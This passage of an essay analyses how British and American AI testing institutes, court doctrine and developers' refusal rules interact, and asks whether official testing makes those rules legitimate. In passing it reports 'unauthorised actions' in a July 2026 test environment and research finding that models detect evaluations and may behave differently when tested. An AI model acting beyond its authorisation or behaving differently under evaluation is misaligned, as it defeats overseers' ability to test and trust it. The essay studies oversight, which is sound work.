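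Reasons are more useful when someone can contest them. A developer could appeal to a judge with access to the secret evidence, as British courts already allow in some national security cases. The company might never see the most important evidence against it, but the possibility of an appeal would give officials a reason to check that evidence before acting. Parliament could also decide whether users have any right to complain, since customers who lose a useful tool have different interests from the developer, which may prefer to settle quietly with the government.

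Legislators would also keep some control after passing the law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and congressional override. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership instead of the security agencies. In Britain, ministers could propose the risk thresholds and Parliament could vote on them. The country would then have a public standard to compare with the companies' own.

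A statute would also have drawbacks. Thresholds written into an Act would soon be out of date, so Parliament would probably have to let ministers revise them, which would restore some of the discretion the law was supposed to limit. Developers might also become more guarded with testers who could use a finding against them. Companies give UK AISI internal guidance and unreleased safeguards partly because it is not their regulator.

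Parliament could reduce that last problem by separating testing from permission. It could require developers to give UK AISI access and require the institute to publish its findings, while leaving any power to stop a release with a minister or a different regulator. UK AISI would then report its findings without deciding whether a model could be released, and whoever blocked a model would have to do so openly and answer for it.

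## When does the law treat a private rule as the government's?

Courts can hold officials accountable for government acts. If a company writes a refusal rule under official influence, a court can intervene only if the law treats the rule, or the pressure behind it, as a public act. The American and British tests for this come from disputes about nursing homes, railways, insurers and takeover bids. None of the leading cases concerns an AI model, so applying the tests to AI takes some guesswork.

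### What changes when a rule is public

The US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts set aside many agency decisions that have no reasonable basis. Private companies don't owe their customers these protections. Anthropic can refuse to answer a question about toxins without a hearing, and the user can usually rely only on contract and consumer law, which leave companies a lot of freedom to limit their own services. Anthropic may also have a constitutional defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to show in their feeds as protected expression, though courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to AI.

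Anthropic benefited from these public duties in August 2026, when it won most of its lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the administration had retaliated against the company for public criticism and penalised it without a fair process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, written after officials had already taken two of the three disputed actions. The judge left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere, but wrote that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

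Anthropic did not have to prove that the government was responsible for the penalties, because the president and the defense secretary had announced them on social media and explained what they disliked about the company. A user whose question Claude refuses would first have to show that officials were involved in the refusal.

### Coercion and significant encouragement

*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) is a leading U.S. Supreme Court case on when a private decision counts as the state's. Private nursing homes in New York could move patients to facilities that offered less care. Patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, wanted notice and a hearing first, which the Constitution guaranteed only if the transfers were acts of the state. New York licensed and subsidised the homes and adjusted a patient's benefits after a transfer, but the patients lost because doctors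 and administrators had made the decisions by medical standards that the state had not set.

The Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave "such significant encouragement, either overt or covert," that the law must treat the choice as the state's own. Approving of the decision or going along with it is not enough. New York's case was also helped by the fact that its officials could not approve or reject individual transfers. CAISI's testing agreements give it no such power over releases, so the American government could make the same argument about a developer's rule.

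In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court found government action in a scheme that was partly optional. Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents. In some other situations, such as when a driver ignored a signal, the rules allowed but did not require breath or urine tests. The Court treated both kinds as government searches. It counted the optional tests because the regulator had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, forbidden railways to bargain away the power to test, and given itself a right to the results. The unions still lost because the Court found the tests reasonable, so a challenger who proves that a rule is the government's must also prove that it is unlawful.

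Under these two cases, Anthropic's nuclear classifier is harder to categorise than most private measures based on official advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) supplied the indicators that the classifier looks for and confirmed its labels, whereas New York had not set the medical standards in *Blum*. But Anthropic chose to build and run the classifier, no regulation removed legal obstacles to it, and the two sides tested it without giving NNSA real users' conversations. A court would probably treat the monitoring as private. If NNSA gained a right to see every flagged conversation, the arrangement would look much more like the railway tests.

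### Pressure on a company to silence someone else

A person can also directly challenge government pressure on a company, without arguing that the company's decision became the state's. Americans call such pressure "jawboning". AEI, a Washington think tank, describes it as informal censorship, in which the government presses private businesses to change their own views or suppress other people's.

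An early example is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The police also received the lists, and one distributor stopped supplying the listed books after an officer visited him to ask what he had done about them. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unlawful system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats.

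*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to go easier on the insurer Lloyd's for other breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not use the threat of their powers to punish or suppress views they dislike. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The ruling only allowed the NRA to continue its case. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo could not be personally liable because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

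Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, argues that *Vullo* should end a long disagreement among lower courts about which kinds of pressure are unlawful. In Lakier's reading, the legality of pressure depends on whether officials used their informal power intentionally. This test would make it harder for officials to avoid liability by choosing polite words, but plaintiffs would need evidence of what the officials meant to achieve, such as emails, which most AI users will never see.

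State officials have already put this sort of pressure on AI developers. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to several of them about chatbot answers unflattering to President Trump. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected that one politically sensitive answer could now set off an investigation. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quoted two First Amendment experts who thought *Vullo* gave the companies a strong legal position. The companies' position would be weaker if officials asked for tighter limits on hacking help, since a method for breaking into a server is not obviously a "view" the government dislikes.

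*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided less than a month after *Vullo*, is a bigger obstacle for users. Two states and five individuals sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to bring a case, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The plaintiffs had not shown that a particular platform restricted their posts because of a particular official's pressure, or that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure began.

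AI developers also have their own reasons for refusing requests. OpenAI, for example, would want to stop people from using its models to make weapons even if no official had raised the issue. If UK AISI or CAISI reports a weakness and OpenAI tightens a classifier, a chemist whose request the classifier then blocks would have trouble proving that OpenAI would have allowed the request without the report.

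### Handing public power to companies

American courts also limit how far the government can give its own powers to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most of the miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to private people regulating their own competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), however, it upheld a scheme that charges telecoms firms to subsidise telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company makes the projections behind the charges, but the Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission, a public regulator, makes the final decision.

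Neither case helps a blocked user much, because a developer's refusal rule applies to its own service and doesn't regulate its rivals. That would change if the government made one group's standard binding on every developer. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could plausibly become such a standard. The Commerce Department could probably use the scale as advice when deciding whether to restrict a model, but letting those four companies decide when a smaller rival had to withdraw one would be legally risky.

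### The British tests

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate rights such as privacy and free expression. The duty also covers a private body with "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the council had placed a woman with Alzheimer's disease in a care home run by a company and was paying most of the fees. The company tried to remove her after a dispute about her family's behaviour. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that the company was providing a commercial service and so was not bound by the Act. Parliament changed the law the next year for residents in her position but did not change the general test.

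Judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully and fairly, can reach further. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, which policed company takeovers without legal powers of its own. The government relied on the panel instead of legislating, and other bodies could punish firms that ignored it. Datafin, the bidder that had complained about a ruling, lost on the facts. Six years later the same court refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of a racehorse belonging to the Aga Khan. The club controlled British racing, but its power over him came from his agreement to its rules.

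An AI developer is closer to the Jockey Club than to the Takeover Panel, because its users accept its terms and no minister has made it a regulator. British courts would be more likely to intervene if the leading developers set up a joint body to decide what all their models refuse, and ministers relied on it as a reason not to pass a law. UK AISI is part of the government, so a court could review its conduct. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* describes UK AISI's testing as a more institutionalised government role than the American framework, but testing a model does not turn the developer's rules into government rules.

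### The tests applied to four situations

The table applies these tests to AI developers. Its answers are analysis, not settled law, and a court with access to private messages could reach different ones.

| What the company does | Example | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own rule after a government test | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost certainly private: officials measured and the company decided | Almost certainly private |
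| Adopts official advice | OpenAI repairs a classifier after a report from UK AISI | Probably private, unless officials set the standard and press the company to use it | Probably private, though a court might review how officials gave the advice |
| Delays a release on request | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at first | Uncertain: depends on whether the request carried a threat | Delay probably private; a court might review a minister's request |
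| Obeys an order | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | State action, at least for whatever the order required | The order would be a public act, but ministers currently have no power to make one |

The request to OpenAI is the hardest case to decide. The government had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models two weeks before GPT-5.6's limited launch. The Center for American Progress considers the ban an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when officials punish companies for refusing.

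The government would reply that OpenAI had its own doubts about misuse, and that the White House denied having any power to grant or refuse permission. No official is publicly known to have threatened OpenAI, so a court would probably not find coercion, though the timing makes the argument for it plausible. A customer who waited 13 days for the model would also have to identify a right that the delay violated. The First Amendment is the obvious candidate, but officials seem to have been concerned about what the model could do to computers, which has little to do with anyone's opinions.

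Even with the order, it is hard to say whether the government caused the whole shutdown. The Commerce Department barred only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell users apart. An American customer could argue that the government was responsible for all of it, since Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. The department could answer that it never asked Anthropic to cut off Americans. The customer has the better argument, because officials should expect a broader shutdown when a company has no other way to carry out their order.

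The classifier that Anthropic added before the order ended falls between two rows of the table. No known order required it, but Anthropic trained it while the government was keeping the model off the market. That looks more like coercion than anything in *Blum*, where New York had put no comparable pressure on the nursing homes. A court's view might depend on letters and meeting notes that neither side has published.

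### The lawsuit over the June directive

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, is a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A developer has good reasons to let someone else sue if it wants its product back and will need the same officials' goodwill for the next one.

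According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The last claim faces a serious obstacle because Congress exempted decisions under the export law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. A court could still decide whether the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it is hard to win a claim that an agency exceeded its powers. Anthropic lost a similar claim in the supply chain case, though it won nearly everything else.

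Legion also argued that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from controls. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules lack this protection. Since the Commerce Department relied on export law, Legion may be invoking the wrong statute.

Lawyers disagreed about the order's basis from the start. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to carry out cyberattacks. But Rozenshtein doubted that remote use was itself an export, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers to justify a total ban.

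Other critics focused on procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department often uses private letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers, and objects that a one-off letter like this one leaves the industry and the public unsure what the threat is. The R Street Institute called the directive the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. That fairly describes the effect on Anthropic, although the directive came after the release, and other developers did not need a licence to launch.

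Legion's case may now be moot, with nothing left for a court to decide, because the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an earlier dispute about arms-export licences as moot after the State Department agreed to resume processing the exporter's applications. The exporter accepted that this solved its immediate problem, but the court did not decide the broader question of whether the Administrative Procedure Act applied to such refusals.

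Legion could reply by citing a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the FBI had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic, so Legion could make a similar argument. An earlier case is discouraging, however. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for encryption software. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated free speech, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the free speech question.

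### Official influence without legal responsibility

In *Blum*, the Supreme Court held that constitutional standards apply only when the state is responsible for the particular conduct at issue. That rule makes sense for AI testing too. If every fix that followed a government bug report counted as a government act, UK AISI and CAISI might report fewer bugs, and developers might hesitate to fix them. Developers would also lose some freedom to decide what their products do.

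But the same line lets officials influence many refusals without being accountable for any of them. Suppose CAISI advises a developer that a type of debugging request is risky, and the developer blocks it for everyone. If a programmer complains, the developer can say that it followed expert advice, and CAISI can say that the developer made the decision. Both statements would be true, and the programmer would probably have no public-law claim against either. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) lists executive orders, a presidential memorandum and export directives among the American rules on these models, but reports "no overarching set of federal regulations". No general statute therefore gives the programmer a right to complain.

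The developer is in the best position to sue because it knows what officials said to it, but it may not want to. Users may be keen to sue, but *Murthy* requires them to link a specific restriction to specific official pressure, and they usually don't have the evidence. A dated public record of official requests, with sensitive details removed, would help them by letting a court see whether the request or the rule came first, though it would not make a private rule the government's.

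Users outside the United States have even less legal protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, a biologist in Nairobi would have no free-speech claim even if an American official had dictated the refusal. The claim would fail for lack of rights rather than lack of standing. Legion's Canadian developers lost access to Fable, but their American employer went to court.

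Britain's Human Rights Act mainly protects people within the country, with some exceptions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights let two people living abroad complain about British surveillance because their messages would have been intercepted and searched in Britain. The connection to Britain is much weaker when UK AISI advises a company in San Francisco, which then blocks a question from a biologist in Kenya. The biologist's best hope is probably that an American customer objects to the same rule and sues.

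## Are the institutes independent enough to give a public judgment?

Users can rarely challenge a refusal in court, so they have more reason to care whether the officials who tested the model could speak freely. A government test is worth much more to them if the institute could have published a conclusion that the developer or a minister disliked. UK AISI argued similarly in 2024 that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because of their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest".

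An institute is independent of a developer if the company cannot stop a test, shape the result or punish the institute for publishing it. It is independent of the government in power if ministers can set its budget and broad remit but cannot single out a company for harsh treatment or change a finding. It also needs enough technical skill to design and interpret its own tests, or it will have to rely on the developer's explanation of the results.

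### Access by consent

Six months after the Bletchley summit, three of the four main developers had not given UK AISI the early access to their newest models that it had requested, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). When testers did get access, they could usually prompt a model and read its answers, but could not examine its training data.

Access has improved a great deal since then, and by July 2026 the three leading developers were all providing models before release. But access still depends on their consent. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that a developer can withdraw at any time and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when one refuses. If UK AISI publishes nothing about a new model, readers cannot tell whether the developer refused, the tests are unfinished, or the institute found nothing worth reporting.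 The institute could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the models it asked for and the replies it got.

Testers who will need access to a company's next model have a reason to be gentle about the current one. But developers also have reasons not to cut off access after a bad report. They get free expert testing, and shutting out a government institute would make them look as if they had something to hide. Six weeks after UK AISI published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release. That is encouraging, though other developers might be less tolerant of criticism.

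The institutes can test open models without anyone's consent, because anyone can download the weights. In 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, an open model from China, was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The institutes therefore have the most freedom to test models from developers they deal with least, but they depend most on the companies with the most capable models.

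Even when the institutes get access, they do much of their work in private, and public accounts of it can be hard to reconcile. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. OpenAI had described more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes or policy changes. The two accounts may cover different flaws. UK AISI could clarify this publicly without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

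### Staff, computing power and partnerships

UK AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from the institutes to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, and according to CEPA, someone who helped set up the British institute is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco.

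An institute that refused to hire from developers would know much less about how models fail. A tester's next job probably threatens independence more than the last one, because someone who hopes to work for a developer in a year has a reason to judge its product leniently now. Public bodies can manage these conflicts in ordinary ways, by making staff declare their shares, keeping them off work on a former employer, and imposing a waiting period before they join a company they have tested.

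Developers can also provide resources for the testing. When the US government lifted its export controls in June 2026, Anthropic promised that its technical staff would work with government evaluators, and offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It also offered to contribute tests and tools that officials could use across the industry. If officials accepted them, Anthropic would help design the tests for its competitors.

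Some of this help is hard to avoid, because a closed model usually runs on computers the developer controls, and the developer's engineers know best how to set it up. The offer would become a problem if CAISI came to rely on computing power donated by Anthropic for its other research, since the company could end that work by withdrawing the donation. This risk is probably greater for CAISI than for UK AISI, which has more generous public funding and priority access to public computers.

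Anthropic made the offer in the same post where it reported that CAISI's researchers thought its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Nothing suggests that the praise was connected to the offer, but CAISI could have removed any doubt by publishing its findings itself.

A regulator can take industry money and remain independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that industry often covers part of this through fees or levies. A company that owes a levy by law must keep paying even if it dislikes a finding, but Anthropic can reduce a voluntary allocation at any time.

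The British government also wants the developers' products and their help with economic growth. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers better online public services, support for start-ups, and continued research by Anthropic and UK AISI on security risks. The government published it on the day UK AISI took its present name. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the deal and the institute's change of focus together, though the timing does not show that one led to the other.

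That December, ministers signed a more detailed, three-year agreement with Google DeepMind, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's leading models. The company also plans to explore a "Gemini for Government" service and to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a related research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications, so the institute writes papers with the staff of a company whose models it tests.

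Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither has a clause on who may publish a test result or whether the company can object to a draft. Under the one with Google DeepMind, taking part will not help or hurt the company in competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in procurement. But if UK AISI found a serious weakness in Gemini a month before ministers planned to put it into schools, the procurement clause would not help with the conflict between issuing a warning and going ahead with the launch. The institute has since moved to the centre of government, but a prime minister also has to worry about growth.

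The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents UK AISI's "close working relationships" with developers as a strength. These relationships probably help get flaws fixed quickly, but they offer the public less reassurance that the institute would criticise a company that refused to fix one.

### Political direction

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has a direct interest in its findings. NIST announced in May 2026 that Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflect his directives, but NIST did not say what those directives required. CAISI's role as point of contact requires it to stay on good terms with companies, which may make it awkward to tell the public that one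 of their products is unsafe.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers praised Fable 5's original safeguards even though Lutnick had restricted the model. If that is accurate, it suggests that they felt free to disagree with him. The evidence would be stronger if they had been able to say so publicly.

Kelly, who ran the institute under President Biden, left within weeks of President Trump's return to office, and by May 2026 the director was Chris Fall. New governments often replace officials, so this is not a sign of interference. But a fixed term, or a duty to give Congress reasons for removing the director, would make it safer for CAISI to publish findings that embarrass the secretary.

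The Pentagon added to the political difficulty in March 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. CAISI, another part of the government, continued its partnership with the company to test whether Claude refused enough dangerous requests.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. Rita Lin, a judge in California, ruled against the government in August. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*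 (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

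Neither court was deciding whether Claude's safeguards against weapons or hacking worked, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon influenced CAISI's tests. By late June an administration source was telling Axios that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government". But when relations change this much in a few months, CAISI's findings about Anthropic are harder to interpret, because readers may wonder whether a finding, favorable or not, was affected by how the company and the administration were getting along at the time.

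UK AISI has faced no comparable quarrel, but it has little legal protection if one comes. Rost notes that its mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months, and ministers could change it again without a vote in Parliament. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts and has no say over taxes, is a model for stronger legal protection. An Act of Parliament requires it to work impartially, and the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair.

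Such an Act would not protect UK AISI from the American government. A Commons committee warned in July 2026 that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The delay to UK AISI's testing that September, reportedly at the White House's request, suggests the warning was justified.

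### Unwelcome findings

UK AISI's record is the best evidence against these doubts. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. The developers of both models have partnership agreements with the British government. The institute also acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that weaknesses in its own testing environment had contributed to the unauthorised actions of July 2026. An institute that cared mainly about its reputation would probably have disclosed less.

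Public money pays for UK AISI, so a developer cannot cut its staff's salaries after a bad report. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, concludes that lasting funding from outside the industry would help independent monitoring more than any other structural change. UK AISI already has funding from outside the industry, at least for as long as ministers keep providing it.

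UK AISI's technical skill is also widely respected. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised a later Ada Lovelace Institute report that praised the institute's technical capacity as world-class but found that it relied on voluntary cooperation and was cut off from regulatory action. Skill may not be enough if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Rost cites research in which leading models detected evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal how it will behave in ordinary use. That would make a reassuring result less reliable, even from an independent tester.

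On this evidence, UK AISI is independent enough for readers to believe the bad news it publishes. Its silence and its praise deserve less weight because developers can refuse it access and much of its work is private. CAISI may be just as honest, but it has published too little of its work on American models for outsiders to tell.

### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

American financial regulators relied on credit rating agencies' judgments before 2008, with bad results. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and from 1975 brokers could hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies had rated highly. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a bond's issuer needed a good rating even if investors learned little from it. The issuer paid for the rating and could go to another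 agency if the first was too strict.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year. Rating agencies had always described their ratings as opinions, much as the AI institutes warn that a test is not a certificate. Calling them opinions had little effect once public rules gave the ratings legal consequences. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

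Developers can also offer a model first to whichever institute or private evaluator they find easiest to deal with. But they do not pay UK AISI or CAISI for a verdict, and neither institute earns more by testing more models. No general rule in Britain or the United States rewards a developer for a good result. The resemblance would be much closer if insurers or government buyers began to treat a CAISI test as sufficient proof of care, because developers would then want the test as a credential, whatever the results showed.

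The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is a better comparison for Anthropic's offer of staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets selected employees on Boeing's payroll do some of that work on its behalf, partly because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. According to a House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft, 39 per cent of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure.

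The committee also found that some of these employees knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, but the employees did not tell the FAA. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and some of the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft did not know about the change. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

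CAISI could likewise come to depend on a developer's engineers to tell it about a bad result or a late change. But Anthropic offered staff to work beside government testers, not to sign findings for them, and CAISI does not certify models. The FAA's failure was worse because it had officially assured passengers that the aircraft was safe. The FAA could also demand information from Boeing and ground the aircraft. UK AISI and CAISI have neither power, so they could not legally compel a developer's engineers to hand over something they had withheld.

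Developers' engineers can still be useful in a narrow role, such as helping to run the model while government staff choose the tests, keep the full records and judge the results.

### What to look for in a published evaluation

Readers can check for several signs of independence without any technical training:

- The institute published the findings itself. UK AISI did this for the Zero Energy test, but only Anthropic has reported CAISI's praise of Fable 5's safeguards.
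- The institute named the model and version it tested, and explained whether the developer changed anything before release.
- It disclosed how long it had, and what access it asked for but did not get.
- It listed any staff, computing power, test questions or money that the developer supplied.
- It chose the tests, and made clear who set the threshold. UK AISI built Zero Energy, but OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical".
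- It disclosed whether the developer or a minister saw a draft, and whether either could change or delay it.
- The testers declared any shares in the developer and any recent jobs there.
- It reported faults in its own test, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy.
- Another body could repeat the work. UK AISI helps with this by making Inspect, its testing software, freely available.

An evaluation can fail to meet several of these conditions and still be correct. The rule about drafts probably matters most, because a developer or minister who can soften or delay a report can also influence what readers learn about the other conditions.

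## Does official involvement make a developer's rule legitimate?

Even if UK AISI were completely independent and right about how dangerous a model is, users could still ask why they should accept the rule the developer then writes. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and setting penalties for breaking them. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has this right. A government's praise might lead millions of people to trust a bad rule, and a good rule might be unpopular because nobody has explained it.

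A developer whose model refuses to write attack code can argue that it needs no right to rule its users, because they can go to another developer. Similarly, a locksmith who won't teach strangers to pick locks needs no right to rule them, because they can ask another locksmith. This argument is weaker if the few developers with the best models consult the same officials, block the same requests, and close the accounts of people who try to get around the block.

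A refusal also differs from a law because the software enforces it, so the user cannot simply disobey, though she can look for a jailbreak. Buchanan and Keohane think that a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere with them, whatever they think of a particular rule. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even the silly ones. If a developer's refusals are legitimate in this sense, an honest programmer has some reason not to try to get around a block, even when she is sure it is a mistake.

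### Evidence, permission and answerability

Official involvement could provide better evidence that a developer's rule is right, permission from someone entitled to give it, or accountability to the people the rule affects. The institutes mostly provide evidence, but people can easily assume that they also provide permission and accountability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis and UK AISI's finding that an expert broke a model's safeguards in ten minutes are both examples of theoretical authority. The finding is a good reason to believe the safeguards were weak, but it does not entitle the institute to order a repair, or the developer to make every user accept the drawbacks of one.

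The philosopher Stephen Darwall illustrates the difference between giving good advice and having authority with a financial adviser whose client would do better by following all her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but he is not accountable to her, and she has no standing to demand that he comply.

Permission has to come from a body with the power to give or refuse it. The Commerce Department had that power over exports of Fable 5, and when it withdrew the export controls, it allowed Anthropic to serve foreigners again. But the department did not publish evidence that Fable was refusing the right requests, so its decision gave users no better reason to trust the rule.

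A developer can have both evidence and permission for a rule without being accountable to the people it affects. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and the ability to punish a failure. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries but not to the people its decisions affect. In June 2026, Anthropic was similarly accountable to a department that could take its main product off the market, and much less accountable to the programmers whose requests it blocked.

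### Would users do better by deferring?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most promising account of how expertise could give someone authority. Under his "normal justification thesis", person A has authority over person B if B would act better on the reasons she already has by treating A's directives as binding than by deciding for herself. The directives should rest mainly on those reasons. Once issued, they replace some of them, so B does not have to weigh everything again each time. Raz calls this the service conception, because the authority's job is to help the people it directs.

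Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, but has no views about toys, does better to follow the ban than to reopen the argument. Raz limits this reasoning, since on some matters, such as choosing a present for a parent, it can be more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

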